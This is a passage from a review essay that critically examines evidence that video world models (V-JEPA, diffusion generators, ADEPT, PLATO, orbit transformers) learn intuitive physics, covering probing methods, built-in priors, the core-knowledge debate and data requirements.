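The researchers could train dozens of successive probes for direction, even though an angle is a single number. They counted roughly 40 to 50 features around the transition. The figure of 136 dimensions at layer eight comes from a stricter stopping rule and counts two dimensions for each probe, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. These counts measure how many separate ways direction can be read from the network, so a network that held one compact variable and many copies of it would also produce a high count.

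The researchers then tried to change the direction. They adjusted each clip's representation so that all the chosen probes gave the same target angle, without changing the rest of it. They checked the result with a new probe trained on different clips. Its reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target before the adjustment and 11.9 degrees after an adjustment based on 20 probes. With one to five probes, the error stayed above 50 degrees.

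This is good evidence that direction is spread widely through the layer. However, the researchers measured the outcome with another probe and did not check whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted a ball moving the new way. Its predictor might respond to a much smaller change, or to none of the changes they made.

### Running a video generator backwards

A diffusion model starts from noise, so it has no obvious internal state for a real video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* obtains one by running the generator in reverse. The model first compresses the clip into a latent representation, Z. In normal use, a transformer then calculates a velocity v, the direction in which to move Z at each step from noise to clean video. To go back by one step of size Δt, the researchers used

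Z(t − Δt) ≈ Z(t) − Δt × v(Z(t), t)

where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the clean clip. This is approximate because it uses the velocity at the known end of the step. After 100 steps they had a path from the clip to noise, and at every point on it they could record the output of each transformer block, the equivalent of a layer.

Linear probes were trained on clips from IntPhys and InfLevel labelled possible or impossible. Halfway along the path, the probes on WAN-1.3B, a small version of the Wan generator, averaged 81.27 per cent, compared with 71.36 per cent for those on the large (ViT-L) encoder of V-JEPA 2. Probes on two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat those on the encoders.

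These figures are averages over all the blocks of each network, so the gap may partly reflect how early plausibility becomes readable, rather than how accurately probes can read it at the best depth. For example, an encoder whose probes scored 50 per cent in the first third of its layers and 85 per cent in the rest would average only 73 per cent. WAN's best block reached 88.9 per cent.

Probes scored 50 per cent on the compressed clip before the transformer had processed it. This input must contain the physical signal in some form, because the transformer has no other source of information about the clip, although the paper describes the signal as absent. Zhang and colleagues similarly proved that no encoder can supply the velocity missing from a single frame. The transformer makes the difference between possible and impossible clips accessible to a linear probe. It is less clear how much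 of this requires training, because the study did not include probes of an untrained copy of the transformer.

The states also encoded continuous quantities. For a ball following a parabola, probes on the best block predicted the starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. For starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two.

The result depended on following the path closely. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the clip with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy for WAN fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

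To find out which blocks matter for generation, the researchers added noise to the output of one block at a time while the model generated a video. They then ran the finished video backwards and used the probes to score its plausibility. In WAN, plausibility was easiest to decode at block 22 of 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 lowered the score most. The early blocks also mattered most in CogVideoX, while both the early and the late ones did in LTX. Noise added to an early block passes through more of the network, so these blocks may not be where the model handles physics. Some of the drop in scores could also come from general visual faults that the probes classified as impossible.

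### Why these scores differ from surprise

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys pairs using its own prediction errors, without labels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* trained probes on labelled examples of impossible events and, for its main result, classified clips one at a time. A high probe score means that the network represents possible and impossible clips differently, but not that it treats the impossible ones as less likely, because the probe learns from the labels which representations belong to which kind of clip.

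Labels can have a large effect. Punzo and colleagues adapted the Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) benchmark to this kind of test. Of its 4,943 pairs, 4,771 come from InfLevel and GRASP, where V-JEPA's surprise had identified the impossible clip in 62 and 66 per cent of pairs. Their attentive probe on V-JEPA, which compares moments in time, classified both clips correctly in 95 per cent of pairs.

The table shows how much the ranking of pretraining methods depends on the probe. Random answers would score about 17 per cent on IntPhys 2 and 25 per cent on MVP.

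| Model | Pretraining | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | MVP, linear (%) | MVP, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicts latent representations | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts latent representations | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | Reconstructs pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Reconstructs pixels | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
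| LTX-Video | Removes noise | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

The diffusion model ranked first on MVP and second on IntPhys 2 with linear probes, but last on both with attentive probes. This difference between probes may explain why *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, which used linear probes, reported results that favoured diffusion models. Small differences on IntPhys 2 are weak evidence, because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score with attentive probes varied by about 12 points between runs.

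Punzo and colleagues also tested which cues the probes used. When they replaced each MVP clip with one repeated frame, V-JEPA's attentive-probe score fell from 95 to 11 per cent, so a single frame was not enough. Shuffling the frames reduced the score to 72 per cent. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change the score of V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, which suggests its probe used cues that do not depend on the order of events.

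One experiment by Joseph and colleagues avoids labels. They trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the output of each encoder layer in turn and measured its surprise on IntPhys. The middle layers gave the best results, which matches the probe results. But the earliest layer also did much better than expected from its probe results, probably because the predictor did some of the missing processing itself.

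### Steering a probe with its own weights

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change how a network encodes plausibility. Alam trained a linear probe on layer 5 of the 12-layer VideoMAE-base to classify clips as possible or impossible, then added the probe's direction vector, multiplied by α, to the representation. The probe classified every test clip as impossible when α was 5 and as possible when α was −5.

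This result follows from the probe's arithmetic. The probe's score is w·f + b, where f is the average representation, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. The arrow is v = w/‖w‖, so adding αv raises the score by exactly α‖w‖. A large enough α would produce the same result on a network with random weights.

Alam also found that adding the arrow at layers 0 to 5 changed the classification, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concluded that the network's physics is localised at layer 5 and earlier. This test cannot support that conclusion, because the probe reads layer 5 and information flows only forwards, so changes at later layers could not reach it. Probe accuracy was also similar at layer 0 (69.8 per cent) and layer 5 (70.1 per cent), which gives little sign of a transition. Showing that VideoMAE uses this direction would require measuring something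 the network produces, such as its reconstructed pixels.

### From readable to used

A probe's score is weak evidence of what a network has learned unless it is compared with a baseline, such as the score from a network that never sees motion. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) used real videos of objects with measured masses hanging from springs. V-JEPA 2's representations predicted mass better than either the object's volume or the output of DINOv2, an image model, so guessing mass from an object's size or appearance cannot account for the whole result.

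An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained small networks on velocity maps of simulated fluid flows rather than camera footage. One network learned to predict latent representations, as V-JEPA does. Probes on it recovered enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, with an R² of 0.93, but probes on an untrained network already reached 0.73. A network trained on invented dynamics scored about 0.96, and one trained only on single moments scored about 0.97. For viscosity, which controls how quickly the flow dies down, the latent-predicting network did no better than the untrained one (0.46 against 0.48).

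Modgil also tested whether the quantities a probe can read affect the output. In 21 networks that could draw the flow, a probe predicted how the energy was divided between large and small swirls with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but shifting the representation in the probe's direction barely changed the drawing. Modgil then built a decoder that received overall strength only through a small separate code, and a degraded copy of the pattern through its main route. This made it possible to control strength in all five final networks and the pattern in three. The networks were small and modeled only one kind of flow, but the results show that a nearly perfect probe can rely on a direction the decoder hardly uses.

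Other networks do respond to small edits. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a model with 192 internal numbers that predicted the motion of two colliding discs. They changed its internal state once, along four directions, to represent a different velocity for one disc. For the next 12 steps, without new observations, the model's forecast followed the path the disc would have taken at that velocity. Edits to position failed the controls that the velocity edits passed.

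Four dimensions were enough for Liu and Chen, while Joseph and colleagues needed dozens, but their edits had different goals. Liu and Chen only had to start the model on a new path, and its own calculations then spread the change to the rest of the state. Joseph and colleagues had to alter enough copies of the direction to change a new probe's reading at the same layer. Liu and Chen's model was also much simpler. It received noisy measurements instead of video, and its training had included paths with edited velocities.

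A model's output can also break a physical rule even when its internal states distinguish video that follows the rule from video that breaks it. The V-JEPA 2 encoder retained information about a ball inside a closed box, but the predictor usually omitted the ball from its output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* makes a similar but broader claim about video generators, although it applied its probes to benchmark clips rather than to scenes that generators get wrong.

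Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, came closer by probing CogVideoX-2B on videos that seven other generators had made and people had rated for physical plausibility. In the best layer, a plausible video ranked above an implausible one 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The signal remained when they compared only videos from the same generator, with scores from 53 to 71 per cent, and when they controlled for a measure of general quality. These results are much weaker than those on IntPhys, where clips differ only in the impossible event.

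In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) tested a video generator without training a probe. They paired real videos with physically flawed versions that the generator had made, added noise to both, and measured how well the generator could remove it. The error was lower for the real video in 82.2 per cent of pairs. Real and generated videos differ in more than physics, so this alone does not show that the generator detected the flaws.

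They then used the error to choose among 16 candidate videos and to adjust a video's starting noise. With a fast version of Wan 2.2, the score on the original Physics-IQ rose from 32.2 to 37.5 per cent, and people judged the chosen or adjusted videos more plausible in about two thirds of comparisons. The generator's weights did not change. The generator normally turns noise into a video without scoring the result, so this information affects the output only when another program feeds it back.

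## How much structure was built in

Researchers wrote the program that fed a video generator's error back into its output. Every other system discussed so far also depends on choices people made before training, and some such choice is unavoidable. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. A method can do well only by favouring the right functions when several fit the data. For instance, footage of small pendulum swings fits the linear rule as well as the true one, so the network's built-in biases determine what it predicts for wide swings.

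### Four kinds of built-in structure

Designers can build the form of the physical law into a network. A Hamiltonian neural network conserves an energy whatever its weights are, and training determines only which function that energy is. Some designers assume less, for example only that the law involves acceleration. Others supply the whole equation except its constants.

Researchers can also build structure into the latent representation. They can limit it to four numbers, for example, to match the four state variables of a double pendulum. Object slots are a stronger assumption. They divide the representation into one block per object, and the network processes every block with the same weights. With eight objects, a single learned rule covers all 56 pairwise interactions, counting each direction separately. A network without slots may have to learn collisions separately for different pairs.

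The training task is a third kind of structure, because it determines which parts of a clip the network has to predict and how far back it can look. An encoder that receives single frames cannot represent velocity, no matter how much video it trains on. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BabyZWM to predict a full frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new frame's patches. The earlier frame already shows what things look like, so the patches mainly add information about what has moved.

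The choice of data is the easiest of the four to overlook. With a fixed camera, every change in the picture comes from the scene. If the camera turned from side to side, a method that counts state variables would count four for a single pendulum instead of two, because it would include the camera's direction and turning speed. A plain background simplifies the task even more. When a single white bob moves across a black background, its position is the average position of the white pixels, which a linear probe could find from the raw picture without any network.

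A model described as "learned from raw pixels" can still have all four kinds of structure built in, because the phrase describes only the input. The Hamiltonian network that Greydanus and colleagues trained on video took only pixels as input and had all four.

### Which physical priors help

Papers on physics-based networks have often used their own datasets and scoring, which makes their assumptions hard to compare. Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, tested the main designs on the same 17 datasets, which ranged from springs and pendulums to simulated molecules, a camera moving around a room, and players adjusting their strategies in simple games. In most of the models, an encoder worked out a latent state, s, from five images, and the model then had to reproduce the next 60. These models differed only in the rule that moved s forward:

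- A plain network outputs the next state directly: s(t + Δt) = F(s(t)).
- A residual network outputs only the change: s(t + Δt) = s(t) + F(s(t)).
- A neural ODE outputs a rate of change, ds/dt = F(s), and a numerical solver turns this into continuous motion. One version trained on forecasts both forwards and backwards in time.
- Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models learn a kinetic and a potential energy and derive the motion from them. Lagrangian mechanics describes the same motion as Hamiltonian mechanics but uses velocity instead of momentum.

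Botev and colleagues also tested standard recurrent networks, which carry a memory from frame to frame. They measured the share of each test clip, 256 to 1,000 steps long, that a forecast lasted before its squared pixel error passed 0.025. The table gives some of the results. The last row shows each model's average rank among the seven models across the 17 datasets, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Hamiltonian and Lagrangian (two models) | Neural ODE | Neural ODE, both directions | Residual | Plain | Recurrent |
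|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Varied springs with friction | 0.41, 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum | 0.11, 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.29, 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Camera circling a room | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | – | 0.00 |
| Matching pennies (a game) | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
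| Average rank | 4.47, 4.18 | 2.88 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

The largest gain came from predicting the change instead of the whole state, which improved the average rank from 5.65 to 3.00. Suppose, for example, that each network's output is 0.1 per cent too small. In the plain network, the pendulum's swing shrinks by that fraction at every step, so after 500 steps, or about seven swings, it has lost 39 per cent of its width. In the residual network, the same error affects only the change, so the pendulum runs 0.1 per cent slow and is less than a hundredth of a swing behind after seven swings.

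Botev and colleagues name continuous motion and time-reversibility as the most important priors. Their forward forecasts only modestly support the importance of continuous motion, because the neural ODE ranked barely ahead of the residual network (2.88 against 3.00). Training in both directions improved the rank to 2.47 and helped much more with forecasts backwards in time, where the ordinary neural ODE almost always failed.

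Building in an energy did not help overall. The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models beat the plain and recurrent networks but lost to the neural ODEs, even on a frictionless pendulum and two orbiting bodies, where energy is constant. Botev and colleagues could not explain this and suggested that such models may need different training methods or architectures. However, the energy-based models could run backwards without extra training, and when they learned a system well, their long forecasts were consistently good.

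A built-in assumption can also be wrong for the data. On springs with friction, the ordinary neural ODE scored 0.98, far above the energy-based models. The version trained both forward and backward in time scored only 0.26, perhaps because a damped spring gains energy when time runs backward, which magnifies small errors. But on pendulums with friction, that version scored 0.30 and the ordinary one 0.16, so training in both directions does not always hurt when there is friction.

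None of these datasets included cluttered scenes, and the mechanical ones had no contact between solid objects. Even with these simplifications, no model forecast the 16-molecule system for any useful length of time.

### Planetary orbits: ellipses or forces

In Botev and colleagues' experiments, the models had to find the moving objects in images. In research on planetary orbits, the models are given coordinates instead. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but gave a different, meaningless force law for each sample of solar systems.

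They supported this result with a more general test, the inductive-bias probe, which examines how a trained network extrapolates from a little new data. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a linear function of the true state, meaning the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and had it predict the outputs for other orbits. For any two of these orbits, x and x′, they calculated

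I(x, x′) = −average of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D, and the average runs over all the datasets. The result is zero if the two orbits always get the same output, and becomes more negative the more the outputs differ.

Suppose one recording covers two years and another five, but both end with the same planet at the same position and velocity. The correct outputs depend only on this final state, so a network that extrapolates from the state should treat the two recordings alike in every dataset. Vafa and colleagues compared how similarly a transformer treated pairs of recordings with how similarly a model given the true state treated them. The transformer matched that model poorly. It often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

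Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks may learn only as much structure as their training task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When researchers trained one further to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong but drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves, which was all its original task required. Predicting a planet's next position may likewise not require learning the force that moves it.

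The force in the planetary experiment was also hard to find because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, just as the bob's mass drops out of the pendulum equation. The force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the planet's positions may not determine the force. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. The missing masses probably aren't the whole explanation, because the predicted forces were also poor for our own solar system, where labelled examples could have revealed each planet's mass.

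The researchers also rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins across 100 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun), making each bin 0.0143 units wide. The sun's pull puts the Earth's next weekly position about 0.0145 units away from a straight line through the previous two. Gravity's effect over three neighbouring positions is therefore about the width of one bin, so rounding nearly hides it.

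*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the failure to these bins. The transformer starts with an unrelated, random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on the released network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the unexplained part followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

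The researchers first switched to continuous coordinates, which made neighbouring positions similar from the start. But errors then accumulated so quickly in rollouts that planets often fell into the sun or flew away. They then added random noise to the past positions during training while still comparing the forecast with the true next position. This trained the network to correct errors in its input. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

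The network still did not represent force accurately until they made a third change and shortened the window of past positions it could use. With only two positions, r(i−1) and r(i), a good way to predict the next one is to continue in a straight line and add the effect of gravity:

r(i+1) ≈ 2r(i) − r(i−1) + Δt² × a(r(i))

Here a is the acceleration, which points towards the sun and equals 1/r² in the study's units. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 and the time step is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Adding gravity moves the forecast 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

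With 100 positions, the network can fit the whole orbit instead. Every point on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

r = p − e_x x − e_y y

where r is the distance from the sun, and p, e_x and e_y are constants that fix the ellipse's size, shape and direction. Three exact positions determine the constants, and further positions average out noise. The network can then continue the planet along the curve without calculating a force.

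Results from linear probes matched this account. With a window of two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's parameters with an R² of about 0.9. With a window of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse's parameters.

Part of the result for the short window follows from accurate prediction. By the equation above, each component of the force is a weighted sum of three positions, the two inputs and the forecast, so a probe could recover the components wherever all three are available, even if the network never computed the force separately. The probes also recovered the size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of these positions. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would apply the force to a new task, but *From Kepler to Newton* does not. Its orbits also had one planet and the same sun throughout, so the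 network did not need to learn how force depends on mass.

The longer window gave more accurate forecasts. The straight-line step multiplies random errors in the two positions by √5, or about 2.2, while fitting an ellipse averages the errors over many positions. Anyone choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have picked the one that fits ellipses. The researchers tried a window of two because they already knew that Newton's law is second-order, so two positions are enough to determine the next. They used this knowledge to choose the window, though they did not write the law of gravity into the network.

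### Objects supplied in advance

In the planetary experiments, the researchers had already separated the planets from everything else. Two well-known video models also had the division into objects built in. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presents ADEPT, which combines a learned perception module with a hand-built physics engine. The perception module learned from 1,000 videos to turn images into a fixed list of properties for each object, such as its type, location and velocity. It describes every object as either an ellipsoid or a thin slab, which usually serves as a screen.

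ADEPT then keeps a set of guesses about the whole scene, including the parts hidden from view. The physics engine moves each guess forward in time with some randomness, and the guesses that best match the next frame gain weight. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guesses together assign to the new observation.

Suppose a ball is behind a screen and ADEPT has 100 equally weighted guesses. The ball is still there in 99 of them and has vanished in the other, because the engine occasionally makes an object appear or disappear for no reason. The screen drops and there is no ball. If this view has a probability of 0.001 under each of the 99 guesses and 0.9 under the other, the combined probability is about 0.01 and the surprise is 4.6. The surprise would have been about 0.1 if the ball had been there. The guess without a ball now holds about 90 per cent of the weight,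 so ADEPT can continue from what it has just observed.

Object permanence is built into ADEPT. Its physics engine keeps track of hidden objects, and training only has to teach the perception module to find objects in images.

On 1,512 test videos covering eight kinds of event, ADEPT ordered 79 per cent of the pairs correctly, and it was the only model to beat chance on all eight. Three networks without object representations scored 47, 57 and 63 per cent. Smith and colleagues took this as evidence for object-based representations, but the three networks also differed from ADEPT in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible for the gap.

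The object representation also caused some failures. When a ball appeared to pass through a wall and stop close to it, ADEPT sometimes treated the small difference in position as a perception error and continued to place the ball on its original side. After further training of its perception module, ADEPT scored 73 per cent on object permanence in IntPhys. The smaller V-JEPA models, which have neither object slots nor a physics engine, later averaged 85.7 per cent on that property, though perhaps not on the same clips.

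PLATO, described in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022), replaced the hand-built physics with learned physics. For every frame, it received a mask marking each object's pixels, along with the camera's position. One part of PLATO learned to compress each masked object into 16 numbers. Another learned to predict those numbers for the next frame from the object's history and its interactions with other objects.

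The object masks were in the same order throughout a clip, so PLATO did not have to learn to track objects. When a ball went behind a pillar and came out again, its mask had the same position in the order as before. PLATO still had to learn when and where the ball should reappear.

Piloto and colleagues tested the effect of slots by training a "flat" version of PLATO that compressed the whole scene into one list of 128 numbers, the same total as in PLATO's eight slots. The table shows how often each model had a higher prediction error on the impossible videos in a set than on the possible ones; guessing would give 50 per cent.

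| Concept | PLATO (%) | Flat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89 | 71 |
| Direction after a bounce | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity | 72 | 50 |
| Persistence of objects | 68 | 51 |
| Unchanging features | 66 | 49 |

The gap was smallest for the bounce, the only one of the five tests where nothing is out of sight. Slots may therefore help mainly by continuing to represent objects while they are hidden. But the flat model's score on that test varied by about 20 points between runs, so the pattern is uncertain. The flat model also lacked the masks and tracking, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the slots either.

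Separate object slots alone did not produce a surprise effect in PLATO, which showed none when its prediction module was untrained. After training on 50,000 two-second clips, about 28 hours of video, the module averaged 75 per cent, although the object encoder had trained on all 300,000 clips.

Piloto and colleagues also mention informally that, in their early work, the flat model came much closer to matching the object-based one when the training videos looked more like the test videos. Built-in structure may matter most when events differ from those in the training data.

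### What people supplied and what the networks learned

The table lists the main systems covered so far. Several of them owe part of their success to a narrow choice of data.

| System | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Neural state variables | Frames in pairs; as many latent numbers as the estimated dimension; footage of one system at a time | Variables that fix the coming motion, different in each run |
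| Hamiltonian network on pixels | Hamilton's equations; form of the kinetic energy; two latent numbers; one pendulum | Potential energy; how to read the state from frames |
| Noether network | The assumption that holding some quantity steady improves forecasts | Which features of the scene to hold steady |
| Udrescu and Tegmark's rocket videos | A second-order law; a preference for linear laws; one relevant object | Undistorted coordinates, from which another program found formulas |
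| Orbit transformer with a short window | Coordinates; noise in training; a window of two positions | The force at each position |
| ADEPT | Objects; simple shapes; a physics engine; memory for hidden objects | How to find objects in images |
| PLATO | Object masks; tracking; camera position | A code for each object; how objects move and interact |
| V-JEPA | Masking and prediction of latent representations; a selection of human-made videos | Features that make many impossible events surprising |
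| Generators for the hanging lamp | Earlier training on large video collections; simulated lamp clips; the ceiling's motion and the lamp's dimensions | A swing whose period lengthens with its angle |
| BabyZWM | Pairs of frames; a mask that hides 90 per cent of the second | How visible objects move over a fraction of a second |

The systems that produced an explicit law or a conserved energy had strong assumptions about the form of the motion built in, and they were applied to simple scenes. V-JEPA and BabyZWM had no such assumptions and used more complex scenes, and what they learned is harder to state as physics. Bao's pendulum model is a partial exception, because the preference for Hamilton's equations was built into the search that followed, not the network.

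### The dispute over core knowledge

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of this structure infants have from the start. Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on both the 1985 screen experiment and ADEPT, is the best-known defender of core knowledge. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) proposes six systems that emerge early in infancy, work automatically, and guide learning throughout life. One represents objects abstractly and in so little detail that it doesn't distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

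In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls a cognitive system innate if it already works when an infant first gets usable information about the things it represents, not simply if it is present at birth. A system is learned if such information shapes it. Researchers can test this more directly in animals than in children because they can control everything an animal sees. Spelke points out that when chicks and rats raised in darkness first see the world, they perceive it at least as well as newborn babies do.

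Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in each child. They argue that researchers should treat every kind of stimulation as potentially important until experiments rule it out. Spelke replies that no experiment could meet this standard, since no animal can live without any stimulation. She also argues that learning should not be the default explanation, because then nobody would need to test it.

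Garrido and colleagues argue that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge, because V-JEPA acquired it through a general method of prediction. They also found that the result did not depend on one particular training task. Replacing V-JEPA's usual masks with random ones lowered its IntPhys score by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification.

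The choice of training videos strongly affected V-JEPA's scores. A model trained only on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, scored close to chance. One trained on HowTo100M, a much larger collection of instructional videos, did best. The amount of video alone does not explain the difference, because training on 1 per cent of HowTo100M also gave high scores. V-JEPA has no physical rules built in, but people filmed and selected the videos it learned from.

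Garrido and colleagues' result is good evidence that a network can learn some of these expectations without object slots or a physics engine. It does not show that infants learn them that way, because evolution could have supplied an ability that a network can also learn from video. V-JEPA also covers only part of what Spelke's theory is meant to explain. Smith and colleagues tested permanence, continuity and solidity as parts of core knowledge, and V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity.

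PLATO fits less neatly on either side. Piloto and colleagues regard it as proof that visual learning can produce some physical concepts, provided the learner already represents the world as objects. Spelke says infants have something close to this kind of representation from the start.

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "innate". Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery, such as a training objective or an architecture, from innate content, such as a concept of an object. V-JEPA has only innate machinery, while ADEPT has a great deal of innate content because its physics engine has built-in rules about objects. Garrido and colleagues' result therefore counts against the need for innate content, but not against the need for innate machinery.

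A model's design can make a large difference even when the training data are the same. Aw and colleagues trained both BabyZWM and a version of V-JEPA 2 on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. BabyZWM scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a test in which a hand moves one or two objects, but this V-JEPA 2 did not. The standard V-JEPA 2, trained on much more video, also came close to 100 per cent. The test covers only short movements in full view, so it does not measure object permanence.

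Machinery and content are not always easy to separate. A window of two positions is part of an architecture, but it also reflects Newton's law being second-order. Object slots are part of an architecture too, and they come close to being a concept of an object. Spelke's account also blurs the distinction between innate and learned, because she suspects that experience shapes the brain before birth but that the core systems generate the most important part of that experience.

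## How much video the learning takes

BabyZWM trained on 868 hours of video and the standard V-JEPA 2 on more than a million, but these totals alone do not show which network learns more from less. A fair comparison needs four quantities:

- Unique video is the number of hours of different footage.
- Variety is the range of scenes, people and events in that footage.
- Passes are the number of times training goes over the footage: the hours of video processed divided by the hours of unique video.
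- The starting point is whether the network had already trained on something else.

The number of passes over the training video can vary greatly. V-JEPA's usual training runs for 90,000 steps, each using 3,072 three-second clips. That is 276 million clips, or about 230,000 hours (26 years) of video. With only 128 hours of unique video, training goes over all of it about 1,800 times.

Learning can appear to take less video than it did if the network was already trained. Xie and Alanwar needed only 3,000 steps to teach V-JEPA 2's predictor about balls in boxes, but the network had already trained on its full video collection. The networks in this table all started from random weights. Aw and colleagues compared BabyZWM with V-JEPA 2 on the hand test. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on all three tests.

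| Network | Unique video (hours) | Source | Passes | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 129,000 | Online tutorials | 1.8 | IntPhys | 85 |
| V-JEPA | 1,289 | 1% of the tutorials | 180 | IntPhys | Little change |
| V-JEPA | 128 | 0.1% of the tutorials | 1,800 | IntPhys | Over 70 on every property |
| V-JEPA | 128 | 0.1% of the tutorials | 1,800 | IntPhys 2 | 54 |
| V-JEPA | 472 | Head cameras, 3 children | 0.6 | IntPhys 2 | 50 |
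| V-JEPA | 868 | Head cameras, BabyView | 1.7 | IntPhys | Mid-50s |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million | Mostly online video | Under 1 | IntPhys 2 | 52 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million | Mostly online video | Under 1 | Hand test | 91–96 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 868 | Head cameras, 34 children | – | Hand test | 37 |
| BabyZWM | 868 | Head cameras, 34 children | 10 | Hand test | 95 |
| BabyZWM | 132 | Head camera, 1 child | 65 | Hand test | Similar |

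### V-JEPA on a thousandth of its data

The tutorials come from HowTo100M, a collection of about 1.2 million videos averaging six and a half minutes. Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA on 1 per cent of them and then on 0.1 per cent (128 hours), keeping the total computation the same. IntPhys scores changed little. Even with 128 hours of video, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip more than 70 per cent of the time for every property. Scores from separate runs on the full collection typically differed from their average by 6 to 8 points, so chance may account for some of the drop from 85.

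Repeating clips works better than it might seem. Training crops a clip differently and hides different blocks each time, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same problem twice.

Garrido and colleagues also tried keeping every video but only the middle part of each. The middle 2 per cent comes to about 8 seconds per video, or 2,579 hours in total. V-JEPA still did well, but it generally scored lower than when it was trained on fewer whole videos. For IntPhys, longer stretches of fewer scenes seem to help more than short clips of many. But 128 hours of tutorials still includes about 1,200 different videos, which are far more varied than life in one home.

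### V-JEPA on video from children's head cameras

Su and colleagues tested whether footage closer to a child's experience would help. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, which holds 472 hours of video from three children who each wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The network scored 0.50 on IntPhys 2, which is chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.73 million hours of video, scored 0.52. SAYCam is about 0.03 per cent of the size of V-JEPA 2's training set, based on the totals Su and colleagues report, although they give the figure as 0.01 per cent.

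Su and colleagues also tested the V-JEPA network that Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of video, which scored 0.54, and a pixel-predicting network trained on SAYCam, which scored 0.53. On 506 pairs of clips, random guessing would often score 0.02 above or below 0.50, so these scores do not establish a ranking. They concluded that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for current networks to learn intuitive physics.

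The SAYCam result is weak evidence for that conclusion because the network trained so little. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found from the released file that it had processed 467,232 clips, or about 260 hours of video. That is less than one full pass through its own footage, and the 128-hour V-JEPA had processed about 590 times as many clips. Su and colleagues monitored the training error to check that it had levelled off. But V-JEPA's targets come from its own encoder and change during training, so a steady error does not prove that the network has nothing left to learn.

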